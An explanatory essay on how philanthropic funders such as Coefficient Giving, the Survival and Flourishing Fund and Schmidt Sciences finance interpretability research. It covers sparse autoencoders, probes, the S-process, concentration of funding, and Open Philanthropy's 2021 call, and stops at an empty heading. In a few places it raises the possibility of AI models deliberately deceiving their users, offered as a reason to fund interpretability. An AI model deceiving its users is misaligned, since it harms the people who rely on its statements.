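# Philanthropic funding of interpretability research and its effects on the research agenda

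## What interpretability research is and how philanthropic money reaches it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, mostly by examining what happens inside it. A large neural network computes its outputs from billions of numbers. A training process, rather than an engineer, adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, so the people who built the network usually cannot say how it arrives at a particular answer. Some interpretability researchers want to catch models that deceive their users, some want to control models better, and others are motivated by scientific curiosity.

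A few philanthropic funders have paid for much of the interpretability research done outside the AI companies, most of them because they fear that advanced AI could do very great harm. A funder that supports a large part of a small field may end up deciding what the field studies. It is harder to determine whether that has happened in interpretability than to identify who funded the research.

### Looking inside a network

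A chatbot might refuse to explain how to break into a neighbor's house but readily explain how to replace a lock that the user owns. To do this, its network must have distinguished the two requests. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers as it processes the text. These numbers are the layer's activity, and some pattern in them may represent "this request is harmful". A *feature* is a property that the network represents this way. The harmfulness feature presumably depends on earlier features, such as "someone else's property", and makes words of refusal more likely. A *circuit* is a connected group of features or components that together carry out one computation.

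The feature often doesn't correspond to a single artificial neuron, which is one number in the list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes single neurons that respond to several different kinds of thing. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activity.

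For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features point 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). A feature's reading is the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction, ignoring negative results. If only the first feature is on, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so only the first feature registers. If the first two are on, each reads ½ instead of 1, which identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If all three are on, the activity cancels to zero, so the packing works only when few features are active at once. The first neuron's value also changes with all three features, which makes that neuron hard to interpret on its own.

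Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to try to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network with an encoder that turns the activity x into a much longer list f, mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. A common version trains by minimizing ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes many active entries, and λ sets the balance. If training goes well, one entry of f becomes active on harmful requests and on little else, even though the training uses no labels for harm.

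Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not always work well. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on a model's general pretraining text had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. They also report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

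To build a *probe*, a researcher chooses a concept in advance, such as harmfulness, labels a set of requests as harmful or harmless, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's activity. Probes take little compute to train, but they find correlations. This one might detect rude wording that often accompanies harmful requests, and the model might not use the information anyway. *Steering* tests whether the model uses a feature. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction v to the activity x while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αv, and checks whether the model starts refusing harmless questions.

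All of these are white-box methods, meaning they need access to the model's internals, whereas black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch that tries to reverse engineer a network into algorithms a person can follow, and also the name of the community that grew up around this aim (Sharkey and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include probes). In one of its better-known results, a small model trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Grants for that kind of reverse engineering and grants for lie-detecting probes fund rather different research, even if grantmakers label both "interpretability".

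### The funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient Giving's employees make the day-to-day choices. They investigate and recommend grants, which separate legal entities then award, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Tuna and Moskovitz sit on the board. Coefficient Giving selects causes based on how important they are, how much others neglect them, and whether more money would help.

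Schmidt Sciences funds mostly academic science, with money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a program that concentrates on deceptive behavior, including excessive deference to users and knowingly harmful advice. Schmidt Sciences chooses what to fund through calls for proposals, which are public invitations to apply that state what research the funder will pay for. Its 2026 call on trustworthy AI asked staff and external reviewers to judge proposals, with fit to its own research agenda as one of the criteria.

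The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its stated purpose is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of its grants aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys such life. It relies on invited evaluators and an algorithm called the S-process.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It started in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. Fund managers judge the applications, often by roughly comparing them with the weakest grant they think is worth making.

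Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018. Its staff design giving strategies and recommend grants for the donors to make. Longview also runs its own funds, including one for frontier AI.

Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is a website where applicants post proposals publicly and anyone can donate. It also does regranting, in which a donor gives chosen individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgment. Applicants can receive money within days.

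The six funders' opinions are not all independent of one another. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace much of this giving to one culture, with roots in transhumanism, the online rationalist community and effective altruism. They find that this culture is unusually focused on technical problems, such as the opacity of AI models, compared with social ones. Schmidt Sciences is somewhat outside that culture, but the other funders may have favored interpretability before they considered any particular grant.

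### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

In the S-process ("S" for simulation), each evaluator, or "recommender", states how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant at every level of funding, and software computes an allocation from the answers. There is no vote, unlike on an ordinary grant committee, where reviewers discuss the applications and fund what enough of them like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a round with twelve recommenders.

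Suppose a hypothetical recommender has $200,000 to direct. She thinks an interpretability lab could use at most $200,000 and a policy group at most $100,000. She values the first dollar to the lab at 10 and the first dollar to the policy group at 5, and in both cases the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum. The software gives each dollar to the applicant for which she values it most. The lab therefore receives the first $100,000, after which its next dollar is worth 5, the same as the policy group's first. The two applicants split the remaining $100,000 equally, so the lab ends with $150,000 and the policy group with $50,000. One more dollar to either would be worth 2.5.

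If a second recommender thinks interpretability is worthless and enters zero for the lab, the lab still keeps its $150,000, because he can't take away the first recommender's money. This is deliberate. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the design generally favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

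Applicants also benefit from asking for a lot. If the curves are straight lines, an applicant whose first dollar is worth v and who could use L dollars receives L(1 − c/v), where c is the value of the last dollar the recommender spends anywhere. An applicant who persuades her that it could use twice as much therefore gets roughly twice the grant.

Tallinn fills in similar curves for the recommenders themselves, stating how much he values letting each one direct another dollar, and he can adjust the final amounts. The software also simulates a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" from the average of everyone's answers, which gives consensus some weight, though it can matter little. In 2024, for example, Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms in networks during training, received a recommendation of $343,000, all from the six recommenders in the Main Track and none from the synthetic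 average. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000, of which $195,000 came from the three recommenders in a separate Freedom Track. (Three-quarters of the 2025 sum was a promise to match other people's donations.) Timaeus needed an enthusiastic recommender each time and found one in a different track. Unusual projects can therefore get funding without broad support, but their chances depend on who the recommenders are, which changes every round.

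In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the 2026 round called the process slow and bad for applicants and recommenders, but guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. In 2026 a new platform, Lightcone Commons, opened a version of the S-process to many funders at once. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund all signed up to put money into it, so donors who used to decide separately can now use the same evaluators.

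### One dollar, from donor to paper

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, employed several authors of the review by Sharkey and colleagues. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $251,000 for it. A dollar of that sum passes through these hands, and most of them choose something:

1. Tallinn decides how much to give and for what broad purpose, which is a choice of topic. He also has the main say in who the recommenders are, a choice of people.
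2. A "speculator", a trusted person whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has picked, approves a small advance. In Apollo's case it was $10,000. This is a choice of both project and people, and a real gate: the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had such an advance.
3. The recommenders draw their curves and so choose among organizations and, less directly, among topics. Tallinn can revise the result.
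4. A registered charity, here Rethink Priorities, receives the money on Apollo's behalf. It need not choose any research, but the requirement excludes people. An independent researcher without a sponsoring charity cannot apply.
5. Apollo's managers decide whom to hire and what to work on. The grant is general support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit.
6. The dollar becomes an hour of somebody's salary or of computing time, and the researcher chooses the experiment.
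7. The authors decide which results to publish.

Nobody can trace a grant from the published list to a particular paper, because general support mixes with the rest of Apollo's budget. For example, Apollo compiled the review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and its authors include people from Decode Research, FAR AI, METR, MATS and Timaeus, all of which SFF also recommended for general support in 2024. Other authors worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

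In a call for proposals, the funder chooses the topic before researchers apply. In one call, Coefficient Giving even suggested individual projects, including harder and more realistic versions of an existing test of harmful behavior by AI agents. In regranting, the donor first chooses a person to make grants and learns the topics afterwards. Some grants require no application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has an Initiative Committee that makes grants on its own initiative, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

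### What would count as an agenda effect

An *agenda effect* is a change in what researchers study, or in who does the studying, that would not have happened without the funding. A list of grants cannot establish such an effect because it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. For example, a university lab might win a grant to study SAEs and then publish on SAEs. The grant had an agenda effect if the lab would otherwise have worked on probes, or if its students would have gone into another field. There was no effect if the lab would have written the same papers with other money.

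Interpretability research also receives money from outside philanthropy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for their own interpretability teams, governments support university research and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and venture investors back companies such as Goodfire, whose staff also contributed to the review. If a philanthropist had not funded a particular project, another funder might have. A research trend that looks like a funder's doing may also have started inside a company, with the funder following.

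Philanthropic money could plausibly have affected the research agenda in four ways. The first is through the wording of calls for proposals. A researcher who wants a grant from Schmidt Sciences has a reason to move toward its agenda, but may only redescribe work already under way without changing it. The second is through the choice of people. Someone with a salary and no assigned project will pursue their own ideas, so a funder who knows those ideas in effect chooses which ones to support. The third is through training. A newcomer who spends three months learning to build sparse autoencoders (SAEs) becomes good at it, and may keep using them long after the stipend ends.

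The last route is paying for tools and computing time. Sharkey and colleagues point out that using SAEs throughout a model means training one for every layer, and that each typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. Few academics can afford to do this for a large model. If a funder pays for the computing, or pays somebody to release trained SAEs for free, a project built on SAEs becomes cheap for everyone else, while a rival method with no such library costs as much as before.

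## How much money there is and how concentrated it is

Philanthropists gave about $570 million to AI safety in 2025, and more than 70% of it came through Coefficient Giving. Interpretability received only part of that money, and its share depends heavily on which grants one counts. This section starts with AI safety as a whole because those figures are more reliable.

### Giving by funder

The amounts in this table come from the November 1 version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund warns that many of them are best guesses based on public information.

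| Funder | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its own plan ("up to"), not only for AI |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | 100 | Its own plan, from a job posting |
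| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 (estimate) | 40 | Private communications with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 11 | Extrapolation from grants so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | 10 | Estimate from a pledge over several years |
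| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Extrapolation from grants so far |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Estimate |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis is a British one that pools money from more than a dozen donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools donations and tries to fill urgent gaps quickly. BlueDot Impact trains people for work in AI safety and began making grants at scale in 2026. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, pays for the GTR fund. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

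Even the figures in the 2025 column are uncertain. Manifund got the $409 million by adding up the grants Coefficient Giving publicly lists for two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. That fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97 million to about $85 million within a few weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving changed the dates or categories of some grants. The lists also omit some very large grants, such as $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

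Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for a somewhat different set of grants, covering technical AI safety, security and field-building. It reports commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run for more than one year, so part of the 2026 total will pay for research in 2027 and later. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three.

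Forecasts for 2026 have been both too low and too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. The estimate for Longview fell from $350 million in August to $200 million by November.

### How concentrated the money is

Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. The result, often called the Herfindahl index, is 1 if one firm has the whole market and 1/n if n firms have equal shares. Because the shares are squared, having many tiny funders hardly lowers the index.

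The eight funders with nonzero figures for 2025 gave $566.2 million. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of that, or 72%, and Longview gave 11%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic were the next largest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the funders' squared shares, is 0.54, about what it would be if two funders had each given half the money. It rises to 0.57 without the Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose figure is a guess, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave very little that year. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

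In the 2026 column, Coefficient Giving's share falls to 54% and contributes 0.292 to the index. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012, Macroscopic and Astralis 0.003 each, and the remaining eight funders 0.002 between them. The total is 0.33, equivalent to about three funders of equal size. This would be a real change, but much of it depends on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, without which the index is 0.42.

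More money elsewhere also helps researchers less than the index suggests, because most of it is hard to apply for. Six of the thirteen funders take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they account for $142 million, or about 8%, of the expected 2026 total. Coefficient Giving has open calls for particular kinds of work, and one of its teams takes applications that fit none of them, but it usually finds grantees through its own research. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly find theirs the same way. Outside the six, a researcher with an unfashionable idea about interpretability largely depends on a grantmaker noticing it.

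The staff of a single large funder can still hold many different opinions. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Someone proposing an unusual project may therefore need to convince only two people, which is somewhat like needing one enthusiastic recommender in the S-process. But these grantmakers share an employer, a strategy and, for the most part, a donor, so they probably offer less variety than 43 separate funders would.

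### Separate funds with the same donors

The index also treats every fund as an independent source of money, although some are not. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that Open Philanthropy contributed about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could still apply to the fund, where different people would judge the application, but both sources of money would have shrunk if Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI safety.

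The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to depend less on Open Philanthropy. As a transitional measure, Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million in total. For every $1,000 donated, Open Philanthropy added $2,000, so it still supplied two-thirds of each matched sum.

Some people have also held roles at more than one funder, which is unsurprising in a small field. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, though she told applicants not to read one funder's decision as a sign of the other's. Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh, former managers of the same fund, are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences's program on trustworthy AI. Michael Belinsky, who headed Schmidt Sciences's AI safety program, left for the OpenAI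 Foundation in July 2026. These ties make it more likely that the funders hear the same arguments for and against a line of research, though they don't prove that the funders make the same choices.

The largest recent overlap is at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed Jaan Tallinn's money until 2026. Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second funder in that year's main round and provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million total, or 46%. Moving his contribution into Coefficient Giving's row raises the 2026 index from 0.33 to 0.35.

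That adjustment assumes that all of Coefficient Giving's money is Moskovitz and Tuna's, which is no longer true. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million that year from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Its giving across all causes came to over $1 billion. It is unclear how much of the outside money went to AI, so an exact index by donor can't be calculated, but any plausible one would still be high.

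Double counting, a separate problem from shared donors, happens when money passes from one fund to another and appears in both rows of the table. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund put around $2 million of its remaining money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. By November 1, the Tactical Opportunities Fund had made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Even if all the money BlueDot gives away came from Coefficient Giving, these three overlaps would total about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total. Double counting therefore complicates adding up small grants but hardly changes the overall total.

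A crash in AI valuations could cut several funders' budgets at once, including those of funders who have never coordinated. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth invested in AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that his stake was likely to be worth billions when the company went public. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI.

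### Whether the new money has arrived

Donations from AI companies and their shareholders could soon far exceed all of these figures. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Berger called this a projection, and it covers giving to all causes.

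Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. But Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Very little of this money can have reached a research group yet, and the priorities of many of these potential donors are still unclear. One co-founder is Chris Olah, whom KQED identifies as Anthropic's interpretability research lead. If Olah funded outside interpretability work, he would be both a leading researcher in the field and one of its larger donors, and it would be harder to distinguish the company's agenda from philanthropic ones.

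The OpenAI Foundation has started giving, but apparently not much to AI safety. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, and it has promised at least $1 billion across all its programs over the following year. By late September 2026 it had paid out nearly $200 million in total. In June it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a program that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and model safety. It had not published a list of those grants by November 1. The $250 million in the table is therefore a guess about a broad category, and interpretability might receive only a small fraction of it.

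Schmidt Sciences is also behind schedule. It closed a call for interpretability proposals in May 2026 and planned to decide over the summer, but it had announced no winners by November. The awards from this call are the only 2026 funding in the table that would clearly include money specifically for interpretability, and their total is unknown.

### How much went to interpretability

The strictest count includes only grants with interpretability named in their stated purpose. Seven Open Philanthropy grants, totaling about $3.04 million, clearly qualify: two to Northeastern University, in 2023 and 2024, and one each to Stanford University, the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, Leap Labs, the researcher Neel Nanda and FAR AI. The Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group received $737,000 over two years, which according to Open Philanthropy also covered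 course materials and mentoring. Leap Labs received $230,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs*.

The Long-Term Future Fund adds a small amount. It approved a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner, partly for mechanistic interpretability, but had not yet paid him when Bergal and colleagues wrote their report. It also gave $115,411 to a team under Turner that worked on steering, which counts as interpretability on a broad definition, though the word doesn't appear in the grant's description.

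The total then depends on training and general support. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $316,000 in 2022 to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, some of whom work on interpretability. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for alignment research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. General support is larger still. FAR AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Interpretability is one of several things it does. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for Apollo Research and Timaeus gives these running totals for 2022 to 2025:

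| Rule for counting | What it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The stated purpose names interpretability | Seven Open Philanthropy grants, Turner's stipend | $3.3M |
| Also other work on model internals | Steering research | $3.4M |
| Also training that includes interpretability among other subjects | MATS, ARENA | $4.7M |
| Also all support for organizations that do some interpretability | FAR AI, Apollo Research, Timaeus | $36M |

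The low estimate is $3.3 million and the high estimate is $36 million, with FAR AI's $30 million accounting for most of the difference. The low estimate works out to less than $1 million a year, or under 0.2% of all AI safety giving in 2025. The high estimate falls mostly in 2025 and would be about 6% of that year's giving.

The low number is an underestimate because it leaves out other grants that meet the same rule, such as Open Philanthropy's to EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open language models. It also leaves out all interpretability researchers whose salaries come from general support. The high number includes all of FAR AI's work, whatever the subject, but the true total could still be higher because many other organizations do some interpretability. Applying the last rule to 2026 would give an absurd total, because Timaeus has merged with Resolution and the rule would add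 Resolution's entire $160 million.

The low estimate is closer to what funders spent because they wanted interpretability research in particular, which is money that could have changed the agenda through their choice of topic. The high estimate is closer to the total that could have changed it through their choice of people and organizations. If most of the money is general support, a funder's opinion of FAR AI's managers may have mattered more to interpretability than anything the funder wrote about circuits or sparse autoencoders.

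The grants in the first row give a concentration index of 0.87 for interpretability alone, because Open Philanthropy supplied 93% of the money, but that figure largely reflects which funders publish short, searchable descriptions of their grants. Schmidt Sciences has also supported interpretability, and a proper index would need the value of its awards by topic.

Public records are incomplete in other ways. In the period that Bergal and colleagues covered, 52 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund asked it not to report on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money it paid out. Over the fund's whole history, its public database is missing about 123 grants and $4.9 million.

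Automated tallies introduce their own errors. AI assigns most of the cause labels in Trace, Manifund's database of more than 4,900 grants, and Manifund warns that the labels may be wrong. Keyword searches can miscount too. The Longterm Wiki page on Leap Labs also lists grants for air quality in India, housing advocacy and an antiviral drug because the same funder made them, and a program that counts every grant on the page could add those amounts to interpretability. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now donate the shares they acquire by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so the descriptions of some malaria grants will mention AI and could turn up in a search for AI funding. A reliable total requires reading each grant description.

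Government and company funding is already large compared with philanthropic grants. AI Forge, a program of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness or assurance, which is about half the value of the seven Open Philanthropy grants combined. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from government, companies and philanthropies. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, and Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has put up $5 million for safety research that may include interpretability. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropies back jointly, had over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety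 Fund Grantees*. Goodfire announced in April 2025 that it had raised $50 million from venture investors for interpretability, more than all the narrowly defined grants combined. These sums exclude what Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own interpretability teams.

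## How Open Philanthropy's 2021 call defined interpretability

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI alignment, the problem of building very capable AI systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. Interpretability was one of four topics in the call. Open Philanthropy defined it narrowly, as reverse engineering neural networks, and set six conditions for projects. The conditions are specific enough to compare with what some grant recipients later published.

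### Who wrote it, and on what terms

Chris Olah wrote the interpretability section of the call. He had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and led the Circuits project, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that analyzed parts of an image classifier. By then he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. According to *Interpretability* (2021), Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, gave him feedback and posted the text for him so that he wouldn't have to answer comments. The call had three other topics, and outside researchers helped with two of them, according to Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021). Jacob Steinhardt helped with measuring and forecasting risks, and Owain Evans helped with truthful and honest AI. The third topic was better ways to train models on human feedback.

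Open Philanthropy had settled on the topics before Olah's text was public. Late that summer, it asked readers of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, to comment on a draft. It called this an experiment and said it was unlikely to add or remove topics. The draft, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, did not yet link to a full interpretability section, but Open Philanthropy already asked for "mechanistic understanding" in a one-paragraph summary that matched the final wording. If the call did change what academics studied, Olah deserves some of the credit, because he had developed the approach inside an AI company before Open Philanthropy offered universities money to pursue it.

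Anyone could apply, including people in industry and independent researchers. Applicants could request up to $1 million over at most two years, and they had about ten weeks to apply, until January 10, 2022. The draft had a limit of $750,000 and a deadline of December 1. Open Philanthropy ruled out renewals, though it might invite the best grantees to apply for a larger grant. Grantees had to send a three-page progress report every six months.

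The draft application form suggests whom Open Philanthropy hoped to attract. Applicants had to explain how their project would reduce the chance that AI systems cause humanity to lose most of its influence over the future, and Open Philanthropy said it would examine the answer critically. It especially valued references from people who had worked on alignment. It encouraged larger computing budgets than academics usually request, but limited universities' overhead charges to 10% of direct costs. A professor who had never thought about alignment could apply, but would have had to learn the argument well enough to present it convincingly.

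### The six conditions

Developers can test for the safety problems they anticipate and can probably fix many of them with human feedback. Olah was more worried about problems that nobody thinks to test for. Software engineers catch some of these by reading the code, but a neural network has no readable code. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, are more like the machine instructions of a compiled program. Olah wanted researchers to recover the program from these parameters.

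Two projects help show what kind of work his conditions would allow. One studies curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. The other trains a probe on labeled statements to detect from a language model's activity whether a statement is false.

1. Research should map parameters to algorithms that a person can understand. This admits work that explains why a weight has the value it has. In InceptionV1, for example, the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector are positive at the bottom of the image and not elsewhere, because cars have wheels at the bottom. It excludes work that only establishes what information a network contains. The curve study qualifies. The probe doesn't, since it reads the network's activity and leaves the weights unexplained.

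2. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. This is the only condition worded as a preference. It favors a project that spends two years on one family of neurons over a broad survey of a model's behavior. The curve study fits well, and a carefully tested probe could also satisfy it.

3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms that nobody expected, and so should not assume in advance what the network computes. Olah's example was CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some for pregnancy, mental health and parental status, whereas work on bias usually concentrates on a few categories such as race and gender. The probe strains this condition most, because it can never turn up a concept that nobody labeled. The curve study does better, though it also assumes something, namely that a network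 divides into parts that people can recognize.

4. Methods should work on standard, widely used networks. This excludes a technique that needs a special architecture nobody else uses. Both projects pass. Olah did make room elsewhere in the text for a network that somebody designs to be interpretable, provided that it performs as well as an ordinary one and is as easy to train.

5. Methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding. Olah suggested several standards for "full": explaining every neuron in terms of the previous layer, explaining every parameter, or rebuilding the network with handwritten weights. He judged that researchers had roughly met all of them for curve circuits. Thousands of probes, by contrast, would produce a long list of what a network represents without explaining how it computes any of it.

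6. Enough human effort should eventually be able to finish the job. If each neuron takes an hour to explain, a million neurons take about 500 working years, which is expensive but imaginable. If each takes twice as long as the one before, 50 neurons take more than a quadrillion hours. The condition excludes methods of this explosive sort. The curve study plausibly passes. Probes are cheap, but more of them wouldn't add up to the complete understanding that Olah had in mind.

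The curve study meets all the conditions, as expected, since Olah derived them from the project that produced it. He wrote that he was open to other approaches but expected most proposals to resemble Circuits.

The conditions conflict somewhat with his own list of the questions that mattered most for safety. One was whether a model is deliberately deceiving its users, which might mean that it internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. Training a probe for falsehood is an obvious and quick way to start on this question. Under the conditions, an applicant could presumably use a probe to locate the relevant activity but would then have to trace the circuit behind it, which takes far longer. An applicant who wanted to stop at the probe might have had a better chance of funding under truthful and honest AI.

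### What Olah suggested people work on

The most direct suggestion was to find more features and circuits. Olah recommended this especially to newcomers because the research risk was comparatively low. He thought a careful person could reliably find a new feature, study the circuit that produces it and get a fairly interesting result. He also thought the work taught discipline, because interpretability researchers can easily start describing things that don't correspond to anything in the model.

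This advice may have had more influence than the conditions. A doctoral student needs publishable results within a few years, so a respected researcher's assurance that work on circuits reliably produces them is a good reason to choose circuits. The advice also reached people who never applied for a grant. At least two later invitations to newcomers, a December 2022 guide to getting started on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and Redwood Research's announcement of a research program in Berkeley, link to Bergal and Beckstead's post. The links prove only that the people who included them knew the post.

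Olah next suggested scaling circuits up to larger models, since he considered scaling the approach's main weakness. The largest circuit reverse engineered so far had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-J, a public language model that Open Philanthropy mentioned to applicants, has 6 billion, or 120,000 times as many. Olah hoped that researchers could find structure that removes much of the work. For example, curve detectors for different angles are roughly rotated copies of one another, so understanding one mostly means understanding the rest. He estimated that such symmetries simplify the early layers of vision models by up to 50 times. Even if symmetries helped as much in language models, a 2,400-fold gap would remain.

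He also hoped that networks might divide into modules, so that an auditor would need to check only some of them. He imagined someone discovering that all of a model's social reasoning happens in 0.1% of its neurons, so that any attempt to mislead people would show up there.

The last main direction was *polysemanticity*, which is when one neuron responds to several unrelated features. If an auditor finds a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, this looks like bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is hard to know what to conclude. Olah suspected that superposition was the cause and asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each have a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders later attempted something close to this.

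The call also gave a looser list of further ideas, such as comparing two versions of a model and auditing only the differences. Proposals on these ideas had to meet the same conditions.

### Paul Christiano's comments and other reactions

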